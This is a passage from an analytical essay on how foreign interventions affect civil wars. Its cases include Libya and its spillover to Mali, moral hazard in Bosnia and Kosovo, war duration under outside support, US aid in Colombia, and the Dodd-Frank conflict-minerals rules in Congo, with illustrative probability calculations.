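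By the definitions used here, Gaddafi's fall was probably an intended effect, although the mandate mentioned only protecting civilians. Jeangène Vilmer argues that the interveners could not have protected civilians while leaving in power the man who threatened them, and that most members of the Security Council had openly wanted him gone. In its September 2016 report on Libya, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted by the summer of 2011 into an opportunist policy of regime change, with no strategy for what would follow. According to the website Battle Updates, the British government replied that its objective had always been to protect civilians and promote stability, and that its thinking had moved to regime change only in June 2011, but Prime Minister David Cameron was already speaking of "a future without Gaddafi"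 in April.

### Militias that kept their weapons

Libya's rebels were hundreds of local groups from cities such as Misrata and Zintan rather than a single army. They armed themselves from the government's depots as it collapsed, and kept the weapons and territory after the war.

The interveners had no serious plan for disarming Libya's militias, and President Obama later called the failure to plan for the aftermath probably the worst mistake of his presidency. But Jeangène Vilmer recounts that in August 2011 Libya's rebel leaders turned down the UN's offer of 200 military observers and 190 police officers because they feared an occupation like the one in Iraq. Those 390 people could not have disarmed the militias anyway. A force large enough to try would have needed Libyan consent, which nobody had obtained, and might have become a target itself.

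The authorities paid the militias instead, hoping to control them. Far more men registered for payments as revolutionaries than had fought in 2011, and the government came to depend on groups it couldn't command. In March 2013 the head of the United Nations mission told the Security Council of open attempts to undermine Libya's elected institutions during a dispute over a law to bar old-regime officials from public office. Two months later armed groups surrounded ministries in Tripoli until parliament passed the law.

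A second civil war began in May 2014. Jeangène Vilmer emphasises the two and a half years between the wars, during which Libya held a fairly successful election, in July 2012, and many embassies reopened. He is right that the second war was not inevitable. But militias that had kept their weapons since 2011 did much of the fighting, so the failure to disarm them is strong evidence that the two wars were connected. It is harder to say how much of that failure was NATO's fault. The interveners could not force Libyans to accept foreign troops, but before helping to destroy the only national army, they could have foreseen that Libyans might refuse.

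### From Libya to the rebellion and coup in Mali

For decades, Gaddafi had recruited soldiers from the Tuareg, a Saharan people who live in Libya, Algeria, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso. As his government fell, many of the Malian Tuareg in his army drove home with their weapons. Paul Melly of Chatham House, a British research institute, told The Independent that they brought "huge volumes" of arms.

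The evidence for this movement of weapons is very strong. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, appointed to monitor the arms embargo, described weapons leaving the country at an "alarming rate" in 2013, according to The National's *Libya weapons are fuelling conflicts in Syria, Mali and beyond*. Routes to Mali ran through Tunisia, Algeria and Niger. The panel visited Mali, Niger and other countries before publishing its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014). By then it was following leads on transfers to 14 countries, and non-state armed groups still controlled most of Libya's weapons. The experts inspected seized arms when possible and otherwise looked for several independent sources. Their main weakness was limited access, since they could rarely leave Tripoli when in Libya and some governments did not answer their letters.

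Libyan weapons can reach a war without changing it. *Brothers Came Back with Weapons* (Marsh 2017) compares four places they reached. Large quantities arrived in Gaza and Syria, but armed groups there had other suppliers, so the Libyan weapons probably gave them no new capabilities. In Mali and Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the shipments included military weapons that local groups had found scarce or impossible to get. This comparison is better evidence of an effect than the number of countries the weapons reached, because it considers what the groups would have had without them.

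In Mali the returning soldiers joined local activists in late 2011 to form the National Movement for the Liberation of Azawad, which wanted independence for the north. Its military chief, Mohamed Ag Najem, had been a colonel in Gaddafi's army. The movement attacked the town of Ménaka on 17 January 2012 and then repeatedly defeated Mali's army. On 22 March soldiers furious at how the government had handled the war overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré, about a month before an election in which he was not a candidate. The coup in turn helped the rebels by throwing the army into confusion, and they took the three main northern cities within about ten days.

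By the middle of 2012, Ansar Dine, led by the Malian Tuareg Iyad Ag Ghaly, and groups linked to al-Qaeda had driven the separatists out of the northern cities. French troops retook the cities in early 2013.

All of these groups had local roots. Tuareg rebels had fought the Malian state in the early 1960s, the 1990s and from 2006 to 2009, and many Tuareg thought the government had broken its promises after each peace agreement. Al-Qaeda's branch in the region had grown out of the Algerian civil war of the 1990s and operated for years in northern Mali, where it earned millions from ransoms. Smuggling had corrupted officials, and the army was weak. Jeangène Vilmer uses this history to argue that correlation is not causation and that northern Mali's troubles predate 2011.

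Niger's experience supports him in part. Niger has a large Tuareg population and had fought a Tuareg rebellion until 2009. Armed men also returned there from Libya in 2011, but no new rebellion followed. Niger's government had brought former rebels into official posts, and it disarmed many of the returning fighters at the border or soon after. Mali's government let those who returned to Mali keep their weapons. But Mali had most of the same grievances in 2010, when it had no major rebellion. The most likely explanation is that the fighters and weapons made a large difference because Mali was already vulnerable.

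The evidence for each link is therefore strong, but the effect of NATO's decision on Mali was smaller than the effect of any single link. Suppose that the intervention raised the chance of Gaddafi falling in 2011 from 0.30 to 0.95. Suppose also that his fall raised the chance of a rebellion in Mali from 0.10 to 0.50, and that a rebellion raised the chance of a coup from 0.05 to 0.30. If the intervention affected Mali only through this chain, its effect on the chance of a coup is the product of the three differences:

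(0.95 − 0.30) × (0.50 − 0.10) × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.065

The intervention would then have raised the chance of a coup in Mali from 10.5 to 17 percent. An adviser could understand every link between the intervention and a coup and still correctly expect that Mali would probably not have one. These probabilities are invented, but any realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion.

The people who decided to intervene do not seem to have examined these links. In a published UK parliamentary hearing, a member of the Foreign Affairs Committee complained that there had been almost no analysis of what would happen to Gaddafi's arms or where his African fighters would go, and Oliver Miles, a former British ambassador to Libya, agreed. Others saw part of the danger at the time. In March 2011 President Idriss Déby of Chad told the magazine *Jeune Afrique* that al-Qaeda was taking weapons, including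 anti-aircraft missiles, from looted Libyan depots. Western officials had some reason to discount this, because Déby was on good terms with Gaddafi and had an interest in discouraging the intervention. But the 1990 rebellion in Mali had also begun with men who had trained in Libya, so anyone who consulted a specialist on the Sahel could have learned of the risk. The effect was therefore foreseeable in the sense used earlier, although the interveners did not foresee it.

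### The Sahel and Libya up to 2026

After 2013 the violence spread from northern Mali to the centre of the country, and from about 2015 into Burkina Faso and western Niger. Several jihadist groups merged in 2017 under Iyad Ag Ghaly. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in 2023. The new rulers expelled French troops and turned to Russia for military help, and Mali also made the UN peacekeepers leave. All three countries left the West African economic bloc, ECOWAS, in January 2025. That autumn jihadists attacked fuel convoys heading for Bamako, Mali's capital, and caused severe shortages there. The three military governments were still in power at the start of 2026 but did not control large parts of their countries.

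The evidence does not support blaming the 2011 intervention for all of this. Marsh found that the flow of Libyan weapons declined after 2013, before the violence reached most of the places where it is now worst. Jihadist groups have since captured many of their weapons from local armies. They have recruited by exploiting disputes over land and cattle, and abuses by soldiers and militias have driven people towards them. The intervention probably helped create the conditions in which the groups first held cities and gained recruits and experience. Its share of responsibility for a massacre in Burkina Faso ten years later is small and impossible to measure with confidence.

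Some later spillovers from Libya are much easier to trace. Déby died in April 2021 of wounds received while visiting troops fighting Chadian rebels. The rebels had crossed from Libya, where they had served the commander Khalifa Haftar and acquired weapons. After war broke out in Sudan in 2023, one side, the Rapid Support Forces, received supplies through south-eastern Libya. But even these spillovers depended on decisions other people made long after 2011.

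In Libya itself, the second civil war left rival governments in the east and west. Haftar, who controlled the east, attacked Tripoli in April 2019 with help from the United Arab Emirates and Russian mercenaries. Turkish forces helped defeat the attack in 2020, and a ceasefire followed that October. The national election planned for December 2021 never took place, and at the start of 2026 the country still had two governments, each with foreign backers. Militias fought in the streets of Tripoli as recently as 2025. But the ceasefire has prevented another nationwide war, and Libya since 2020 has been less violent than Mali or Burkina Faso.

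### What would have happened without the intervention

Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thinks the intervention in Libya killed far more people than it saved. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013), he argues that the war was about to end in mid-March 2011, barely six weeks after it started, with about 1,000 dead, and that the intervention prolonged it by seven months and caused at least 7,000 more deaths.

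Nobody knows the death toll precisely. MERIP's *Libya's Lessons* (2012) mentions estimates as high as 30,000 and notes that, by every account, most of the deaths came after the UN vote. Jeangène Vilmer prefers lower figures. In 2013 the Libyan government counted 4,700 dead on the rebel side, with probably no more than that on Gaddafi's side, and another 2,100 missing. Independent databases give totals between 2,000 and 6,000. But he and Kuperman agree that about 1,000 people had died before the intervention, so all but the lowest of these totals imply that more people died after it began than before. The main disagreement is about how many people would have died without the intervention.

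Defenders of the intervention expected a massacre in Benghazi. Gaddafi had called his opponents rats and promised to show no mercy. Kuperman replies that Gaddafi's forces had not massacred civilians in any of the towns they had recaptured. In Misrata, the city with the heaviest early fighting, only 30 of the 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks were women or children, which suggests that the army was shooting at fighters. The Foreign Affairs Committee found such evidence convincing and concluded that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians. It also pointed out that Gaddafi had told the rebels in Benghazi that they would be safe if they laid down their arms.

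The Misrata figures are weaker evidence than they look. Women and children may have stayed indoors, and an unarmed man shot by soldiers at a protest would count the same as a rebel. The figures also cover only the fighting, and many people in Benghazi feared what would come after it. Gaddafi's guards had killed about 1,200 inmates at Abu Salim prison in 1996, and the first protests in Benghazi were over the arrest of a lawyer who represented the victims' families. Alison Pargeter, a specialist on Libya, told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that it had been hard to establish what was happening on the ground and that Gaddafi had always been rather unpredictable. A massacre of tens of thousands seems unlikely on this evidence, but reprisals against hundreds or thousands seem plausible.

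Jeangène Vilmer's larger claim is that without intervention Libya would have become another Syria, where 400,000 people had died by a UN envoy's 2016 estimate. He concedes that Gaddafi, unlike President Assad, had no ally willing to send military support, and that his army was badly equipped and divided. These are serious differences, and Syria is also a strange example of non-intervention, because Iran, Russia, Turkey, the Gulf states and the United States all armed or fought for a side there. The comparison shows that a long war was possible, but is little help in judging how likely it was.

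Kuperman is too confident that the war was nearly over. Misrata had about 400,000 people and was still holding out seven weeks after the rebellion began, though air strikes helped it for the last part of that time. Benghazi was considerably larger. Government forces might have taken it in days, or they might have become stuck in street fighting while Egypt or Qatar sent weapons to the rebels.

By a rough calculation, whether the intervention in Libya saved lives depends heavily on how likely a long war was without it, and how deadly that war would have been. Suppose the war killed 8,000 people with the intervention, and without it would either have ended quickly with 1,000 dead or become a long war. Libya has a little under three-tenths of Syria's population, so a war as deadly as Syria's up to 2016 would have killed about 115,000 people. With that death toll, the intervention saved lives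 on average if the chance of a long war was above about 6 percent. If a long war would have killed 30,000, the chance would have to be above 24 percent.

The threshold rises if we also count later deaths. If, as an illustration, we assume that the intervention caused another 20,000 deaths in Libya and Mali after 2011, and that a long war would have caused no such deaths abroad, then the intervention saved lives on average only if the chance of a long war was above 24 percent, for a war that killed 115,000 people, or above 93 percent, for one that killed 30,000. With numbers like these, someone could reasonably argue either that the intervention saved lives on average or that it didn't. Certainty isn't justified, because no evidence from March 2011 could have fixed the probability of a long war to within ten or twenty percentage points.

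Both sides mostly compare the actual campaign with no campaign, but there were options in between. The interveners could have stopped Gaddafi's army outside Benghazi and then pressed for a settlement. Lord Richards, the head of the British armed forces at the time, told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build checkpoints into the campaign at which leaders could return to a political approach. The African Union also proposed a ceasefire and political reforms in April 2011. Gaddafi accepted the plan in principle, but the rebels rejected it, and it did not require him to leave. Jeangène Vilmer doubts that Gaddafi would have kept his word, but accepts that the interveners could have tried harder to negotiate once the bombing had begun. The rebels had little reason to compromise while NATO aircraft were destroying Gaddafi's army.

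## How outside support changes the choices of those fighting

People in any civil war decide whether to fight, negotiate or give up partly by guessing what outsiders will do, as Libya's rebels did. A foreign government that adopts a new policy towards the war therefore changes the behaviour it was trying to forecast. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that forecasts of a new policy's effects go wrong if they assume people will keep behaving as they did under the old one.

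### A rebel group's calculation

Suppose the leaders of a minority are thinking about rebelling. They fight if

*pV* − *c* > *s*

where *p* is their chance of winning, *V* is what winning is worth to them, *c* is the cost of fighting, and *s* is the value of what they have now. Let the prize be worth 100, the cost 15 and their present situation 20. With a 0.30 chance of winning, fighting yields 0.30 × 100 − 15 = 15. This is less than 20, so they stay quiet.

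Foreign governments now announce that they will protect minorities from massacre. The leaders only half believe it. They think there is a 0.30 chance of a rescue, which would lift their odds of winning to 0.80. Their overall chance of winning becomes

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.45

and fighting now yields 30, so they rebel. An adviser who had watched this minority for twenty years would have seen no rebellions and would probably have forecast none.

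The announcement can lead to war even if the leaders doubt it. They fight once they think their chance of winning is above 0.35, and believing that rescue has more than a 0.10 chance is enough for that. A false announcement can therefore start a war that the leaders would have avoided had they known that no rescue was coming and their chance of winning was still 0.30.

The leaders may also be able to make a rescue more likely. Suppose they attack the police to provoke the army into killing civilians. This raises the losses from the war, as the leaders value them, from 15 to 25, but doubles the chance of rescue to 0.60. Their chance of winning rises to 0.60 and fighting yields 35, so provocation leaves them better off. The civilians, who don't make the decision, might value those losses very differently.

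*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022), a theoretical study, found that interventions that indiscriminately make war less destructive also make conflict more likely. In the example, cutting the cost of fighting from 15 to 5 would lead the minority to rebel even with no prospect of rescue, because fighting would yield 25.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

Alan Kuperman made this argument about Yugoslavia before he wrote about Libya. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman (2008) asks why people who are vulnerable to mass killing would start a rebellion they cannot win alone. They might not believe the government's threats, might expect to be killed whatever they did, might overrate their own strength, or might not be acting strategically at all. They might also expect outsiders to save them. To find out, he interviewed at least a dozen leaders of Bosnia's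 Muslims (now usually called Bosniaks) and at least a dozen Kosovo Albanians, and checked their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents.

In July 1991, as Yugoslavia broke up, Bosniak leaders agreed to stay in what remained of it, but changed their minds within days. Early in 1992 the European Community proposed dividing Bosnia into ethnic cantons before it became independent. The Bosniak leaders accepted this at least twice and withdrew their acceptance each time. They declared independence in March 1992 without an agreement on cantons, and Serb forces soon took about 70 percent of the country. The war lasted three and a half years and killed about 100,000 people. In 1995 the Bosniak leaders accepted a division fairly similar to the one they had rejected.

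Most of the Bosniak leaders told Kuperman that they had expected the Serbs to attack and had known they could not win alone. Hasan Cengic, who was secretly buying arms for them, described their side as "very, very, very weak". But they thought foreign governments would defend Bosnia once they had recognised it as a state, so they timed their secession to secure recognition. They did not secede in 1991, when Serb forces were busy in Croatia, because no government was ready to recognise Bosnia. They seceded in 1992, months before their own army was ready, because they feared the offer of recognition might lapse. American officials had encouraged them to reject a plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons, and hoped that recognition would deter the Serbs. The Bosniaks took this as a promise of protection, but the United States did not intend to defend them.

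These are memories from seven or eight years afterwards, but they are more believable than most because they embarrass the people who supplied them. They are good evidence that the hope of rescue affected what the Bosniak leaders did and when. It is much less clear that Bosnia would have stayed at peace without that hope. Most of the leaders said they would still have seceded if they had known what was coming, but later and better armed. Serb forces had also, by Cengic's account, been preparing for violence in Bosnia since early 1991, and the people who carried out the killings made their own choices.

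Kosovo is a better test in one respect, because the Albanians there had serious grievances for years before they rebelled. Serbia took away their autonomy in 1989 and removed most of them from government jobs. For about eight years they followed Ibrahim Rugova, who favoured peaceful resistance because he thought an uprising would get them massacred. Early in 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full-scale rebellion. One of its founders, Hashim Thaçi, later said they knew any armed action would bring ruthless retaliation against their own people. Another, Emrush Xhemajli, said the attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "become more vicious". After NATO began bombing in March 1999, Serb forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000 people. Serbia gave in after 11 weeks of bombing, and the rebels told Kuperman they had no regrets.

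The usual explanation for the timing of the KLA's rebellion is that large numbers of weapons became available in neighbouring Albania in 1997. Kuperman replies that the weapons only let the KLA carry out an existing plan, and he cites a 1993 press report that Kosovo Albanians were counting on foreign air cover. This is persuasive about the KLA's strategy, but Xhemajli also said that without foreign backing they would have planned for a war of 10 to 15 years and tried to win support along the way. Some of these men would probably have fought even with a small chance of foreign intervention, so the prospect of it may have influenced the kind of war they planned more than their decision to fight.

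### Whether threats also restrain governments

Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, reply that there is little evidence of the effect outside the Balkans. Kuperman's two cases can show that moral hazard is possible, but not that it is common, since he chose them knowing that both had ended in rebellion. By his own count, outsiders sent troops to protect civilians in 20 states between 1990 and the time he wrote. If other minorities had concluded that rebellion works, civil wars should have become more common, but fewer were under way in the mid-2000s than in the early 1990s. Kuperman also cites a 1995 count in which only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups were fighting a sizeable guerrilla war. This evidence isn't decisive, because many rebels lost their funding when the Cold War ended, which could have hidden a moderate amount of moral hazard.

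Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, objects that moral hazard is a concept from insurance and needs redefining before it fits intervention. The comparison is loose, because a driver with theft insurance has a contract, while a rebel leader has to judge whether outside help will come from a few speeches and what happened in a neighboring country.

The more important reply is that governments respond to threats too. A credible threat to intervene may encourage rebels, but it may also deter the people who would order a massacre. Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, built a model to compare the two effects. A simple example shows why both matter. Suppose five minorities will rebel whatever outsiders do, and each rebellion has a 0.50 chance of ending in a massacre. If outsiders promise rescue, they carry it out in 30 percent of rebellions, and rescue cuts the chance of a massacre to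 0.10. The promise may also tempt two more minorities to rebel, and it may frighten governments enough to lower the chance of a massacre to 0.40 even where no rescue comes.

| Who reacts to the promise | Rebellions | Chance of massacre in each | Expected massacres |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise made | 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0.38 | 1.90 |
| Rebels only | 7 | 0.38 | 2.66 |
| Rebels and governments | 7 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

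An adviser who assumes that nobody will react to the promise overrates it. One who considers only the rebels' reaction concludes that the promise does harm, while one who considers both reactions concludes that it does some good. With slightly different numbers, the last row could come out worse than the first. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the two reactions, and nobody has measured either well.

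Kosovo provides some evidence on how governments react. Kuperman estimated that about 700 people had died there by October 1998, about one-hundredth the rate of killing in Bosnia in 1992. He thinks the Serbs were holding back to avoid provoking NATO. That October, under threat of air strikes, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević agreed to a ceasefire and withdrew troops so that displaced Albanians could go home before winter.

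The KLA then moved into the areas the troops had left. Agim Çeku, who later became its military leader, said the ceasefire was "very useful for us" because it gave the KLA time to organise and grow. The fighting resumed, and in early 1999 NATO threatened to bomb unless Serbia accepted terms that included a future vote on Kosovo's independence. Serbia refused, and when the bombing started it expelled much of the population. NATO's threats seem to have worked when it demanded that Milošević fight less brutally, but not when it demanded that he give up territory. Kuperman acknowledges that a government that expects intervention may even speed up its killing to finish off a rebellion before outsiders arrive.

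Outsiders might be able to deter governments from attacking civilians without encouraging rebels. *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (Kydd 2017) considers whether a limited American intervention could have reduced deaths in Syria, and distinguishes between strengthening the rebels and penalizing the government for attacking civilians. In the example of the minority's leaders, a threat to punish generals for massacres would leave the chance of winning at 0.30, so it would give the leaders no new reason to fight. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an air strike that punishes an army for shelling a town also destroys some of the army's guns, which helps the rebels. Kuperman suggests that in 1998 the United States could have told both sides it would stay out as long as Serb forces fought rebels rather than civilians. But the KLA would then have known that it could draw the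 United States in by provoking Serb attacks on civilians.

### Why support can prolong a war

Wars with outside support usually last longer than those without it. In *Third-party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts*, Regan (2002) studied 150 civil conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which had outside interventions. He found that wars with interventions lasted much longer, even when outsiders had helped both sides. Interventions should have shortened wars if they were a way of managing conflict. Help for the rebels early in a war lengthened it slightly, while early help for the government made no clear difference.

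Part of this could be a selection effect, since a longer war gives outsiders more time to join. *External interventions and the duration of civil wars* tries to address this by using the expected intervention in each war instead of the actual intervention. Wars in which intervention was more likely still lasted longer. This approach helps only if the factors that attract outsiders do not themselves prolong wars, and many of them probably do. Regan and Aydin (2005), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, later added mediation to the analysis and found that it shortened wars dramatically. Once they accounted for diplomacy, economic intervention could also shorten wars, so some of the earlier result may have come from leaving diplomacy out.

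There is also a good theoretical reason to expect longer wars when rival outsiders back opposite sides. Suppose a foreign sponsor gives the rebels enough weapons to raise their chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.50, and a rival sponsor then arms the government until the chance is back at 0.30. Neither side is any closer to victory than before. But if the rebels' sponsor also pays two-thirds of their costs, fighting costs them 5 instead of 15, and they prefer it to peace. Outside support has lowered the government's costs too, so both sides can afford to keep fighting.

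Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, estimated how foreign support affects the hazard of a civil war ending, which is roughly the chance that a war still under way will end in a given period. They used data on roughly 300 episodes of civil war between 1975 and 2017. This gave them up to 1,677 observations, one for each year of each war, and both sides had foreign backers in 540 of them. They counted the pairs of states that supported opposite sides, so a war with three states behind the government and two behind the rebels has six pairs. Each extra pair lowered the hazard by about 10.5 percent. If the two states were already international rivals, the pair lowered it by 29 percent. Support for only one side had no clear effect.

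For example, a war with a 20 percent chance of ending each year would last five years on average. Two ordinary pairs of opposing sponsors would lower the yearly chance to about 16 percent and raise the average length to a little over six years. Two pairs of rivals would lower the chance to about 10 percent and raise the average length to ten years.

The estimates cannot hold for wars with very many sponsors. In 2014, fifty states supported the Afghan government and four supported the Taliban, which makes 200 pairs of opposing sponsors. Applying a 10.5 percent reduction 200 times would leave the war with less than a billionth of its original chance of ending. The estimates are more believable for typical cases, since nearly three-quarters of the observations with backers on both sides had fewer than five pairs. Selection is also a problem, because rival states may be drawn to wars that would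 have been long anyway.

Outsiders also prolong wars when they want something that neither side in the country wants. Rwanda, for example, wanted influence in Congo whoever governed there. Cunningham (2010) points out in *Blocking Resolution* that such an outsider becomes another party that has to approve any settlement. If each party independently has a 0.60 chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept is 0.36 with two parties and about 0.22 with three. The outsider also has less reason to compromise, because most of the destruction happens in someone else's country and the outsider gains less from peace than the rebels would.

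Cunningham recorded the goals of every intervention in a civil war since the Second World War. Interveners with an independent agenda made wars substantially longer, and their effect was much larger than that of interveners in general. He suspects that these cases explain most of the general finding that intervention prolongs wars. If he is right, a forecaster should find out what the intervener wants before applying the average from Regan's 150 conflicts.

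The form of support also affects how long a war lasts. In *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, Sawyer and colleagues (2017) argue that money and guns are especially likely to prolong a war because rebels can use them in many ways. The government cannot tell how much stronger the rebels have become, so the two sides find it harder to agree on terms that reflect their strength. According to Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, which summarises the study, wars in which rebels received outside money were less than half as likely to end as wars in which they received other kinds of support. Wars with foreign troops on the government's side tended to last longer, while those with foreign troops on the rebels' side tended to be shorter.

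The finding about rebels makes sense if foreign troops can decide a war. In the Republic of the Congo in 1997, Angola backed the rebels of Denis Sassou-Nguesso, who won within months even though France and several African states supported the president. But outsiders may prefer to send troops to rebels who are already close to winning and would have won without them, in which case the finding would overstate the troops' effect.

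### American military aid in Colombia

All of this assumes that support reaches the people it is meant for, and in Colombia some of it apparently did not. Left-wing guerrillas had fought the government since the 1960s, and from the 1980s right-wing paramilitary groups fought the guerrillas. The paramilitaries massacred civilians and trafficked cocaine. They were illegal for most of that time, but army officers often helped them unofficially. The United States gave the Colombian armed forces nearly $5 billion, officially to fight drugs and insurgents.

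Dube and Naidu (2015), in *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots*, used the fact that this aid went to army brigades at particular bases. They studied 936 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, 32 of which already had a base when the period began. They tested whether violence rose more in the municipalities with bases than in those without when American aid rose. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between municipalities, such as rough terrain, and for changes that affected the whole country equally.

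When aid rose by 1 percent, paramilitary attacks rose by about 1.5 percent more in municipalities with bases than in those without. Army attacks also rose, but guerrilla attacks did not change significantly. In election years, extra aid was associated with more paramilitary killings near the bases, particularly where elections were competitive. Aid had no detectable effect on the amount of coca grown near the bases.

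The United States might have sent more aid because violence was getting worse, either near the bases or elsewhere. To account for this, Dube and Naidu also made an estimate using only the changes in aid that matched changes in American military aid outside Latin America. That aid jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reasons unrelated to Colombia. In this estimate, a 1 percent rise in aid led to about 3 percent more paramilitary attacks.

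These results are weakened by their dependence on 18 years of aid figures, with a large jump near the end, and Colombia also changed in other ways after 2001. When Dube and Naidu allowed for a separate trend and a shift after 2001 in the places with bases, the second estimate stayed nearly the same size but became too uncertain to rule out zero at the 5 percent level. The simpler estimate shrank but stayed significant.

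The percentages also represent small numbers of attacks. The average municipality had about one paramilitary attack every ten years. Doubling American aid would have meant between three and seven extra attacks a year across all 32 municipalities with bases, though a single attack could be a massacre. Because the method compares places with and without bases, it cannot detect any effect that aid had on the whole country.

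Dube and Naidu think the army shared weapons, transport and intelligence with the paramilitaries. Two other explanations fit their evidence less well. Guerrilla attacks near the bases did not clearly fall, as they should have if aid had helped the army drive out the guerrillas and left the paramilitaries free to attack. Accounting for the army's own attacks shrank the effect only slightly, when it should have mostly disappeared if the paramilitaries were simply following the army into battle. Nobody traced enough individual rifles from American shipments to massacres to prove that the army shared weapons. But a United States military inquiry in 1995 found that brigades accused of committing abuses jointly with paramilitaries had received American machine guns, grenade launchers and ammunition.

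In 1997 Congress required the United States to check Colombian brigades for human rights abuses before giving them aid. The Colombian armed forces got around this by moving accused soldiers to other brigades and by forming new brigades with clean records, which the State Department then approved. In 2000 President Clinton waived the human rights conditions on Plan Colombia, a package worth more than $1 billion.

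## Economic measures in war zones: conflict minerals and food aid

A foreign government can also change a war through trade rules or aid, because armed groups live partly off the local economy and adapt when it changes. In 2010 the United States passed a law meant to stop mining from paying for war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and most studies find that violence rose in some mining areas as a result. A well-known study concluded that American food aid increased civil conflict, but two other economists later showed that its method could produce that result even if the aid had no such effect.

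### How a disclosure law became a boycott

Eastern Congo produces gold and the "3Ts" (tin, tantalum and tungsten), which are used in electronics and many other goods. Most of its miners work for themselves with hand tools. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed* (Parker and Vadheim, 2014) cites an estimate of 710,000 to 860,000 such miners in the five eastern provinces in 2007. Armed groups, including units of Congo's own army, controlled or regularly visited about half of the mines, usually to tax the miners. At one site, 12 soldiers charged everyone 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs, or around a dollar, to enter.

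Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American statute on financial regulation, became law in July 2010. It required companies listed on American stock markets to find out whether their products contained any of the four minerals from Congo or its neighbours, and to report what they had done to check whether the trade funded armed groups. Companies could still buy the minerals. Barney Frank, one of the law's sponsors, said it would "cut off funding to people who kill people".

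But tracing a mineral through several countries and a smelter was expensive, and a mistake could damage a company's reputation. Buying elsewhere was easier, since Congo supplied an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's tantalum, 6 to 8 percent of its tin and even less of its tungsten and gold. Two large groups of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP and Nokia, announced that from April 2011 they would stop buying from smelters unless the smelters could prove their minerals did not fund conflict in Congo. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the country.

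Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, had already suspended artisanal mining in three eastern provinces in September 2010. The suspension lasted six months. Many observers saw it as a response to foreign pressure, but some scholars think the government also wanted to regain control over unlicensed miners, many of whom were digging on land it had granted to industrial companies. Official tin exports from North Kivu province fell to zero during the suspension. Some Chinese companies kept buying after it ended, at discounts of up to 80 percent.

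Gold largely escaped both measures because it is easy to hide and smuggle. Satellite images show that forest clearing slowed around 3T mines but not around gold mines, which is good evidence that 3T mining actually declined rather than just going unreported.

The miners and the people who sold them food and tools lost income. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) found that infant mortality more than doubled in villages near the 3T mines, perhaps because mothers could afford less health care. An increase is believable, since researchers broadly agree that living conditions got worse, but its size is much less certain. Infant deaths are rare enough that a modest number can change the estimate a lot.

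### From taxing mines to looting and gold

Parker and Vadheim explain the armed groups' reaction with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit". A gang that stays in a village earns more if people keep working, so it takes only part of their income and keeps other gangs out, whereas a gang that passes through once gains most by taking everything. The stationary gang extorts the villagers, but they may suffer less open violence than they would if it left.

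Suppose an armed group earns 100 a month by taxing a tin mine and could earn 40 by looting villages. It could also attack a rival's gold mine, which is worth 120 a month, with a 0.50 chance of success and a cost of 15. Attacking would bring in 45 on average (0.50 × 120 − 15), so the group stays at the tin mine. A boycott then cuts its income from the tin mine to 30, and attacking the gold mine becomes its best option. A weaker group with only a 0.25 chance of taking the gold mine would expect 15 from attacking, so it would loot instead.

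If this explanation is right, looting should have increased, and so should battles, particularly near gold mines. Alternatively, miners who had lost their work may have joined militias or turned to crime. Scholars reported thefts, robberies and murders during the suspension that fit this account. Parker and Vadheim doubt that it was the main cause, because it does not explain why battles increased around gold mines and not elsewhere. The two explanations could both be true.

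### The evidence on violence

The studies compare territories (districts roughly the size of an American county) where the law should have mattered most with other territories in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. The affected territories are those under Kabila's suspension and a few others where the State Department had mapped mines in conflict zones. Parker and Vadheim first studied 2008 to 2011 and found more violence against civilians, while battles between militias shifted from 3T areas to gold areas. In the version published in 2017, which covered 2004 to 2012, they estimated that the law had raised the probability of looting by at least 143 percent.

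Their data included only 659 mines, probably the easier ones to reach. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence*, repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and followed 70 territories monthly until the end of 2015. Over the longer period, every ten additional gold mines in an affected territory raised the monthly probability of a battle by 1.2 percentage points. The average affected territory had about 47 gold mines, so the probability there rose by about 5.6 points from 12.7 percent before the law, a 44 percent increase. The same calculation gives increases of 51 percent for looting and 28 percent for violence against civilians.

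The results for 3T mines were less bleak. Violence did not increase with the number of 3T mines, and looting may have fallen slightly in areas with many of them. But Stoop and colleagues point out that miners as well as armed groups moved from the 3T mines to the gold mines. Looting could therefore have fallen because there were fewer people to rob, even if those who stayed were no safer.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate, covering the period to the end of 2022. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, the law was associated with a 69 percent rise in the probability of a violent event and a 102 percent rise in the probability of a battle. The paper found no clear effect in territories with 3T mines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress,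 had reached much the same conclusions in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The two analyses use the same data, period and methods, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

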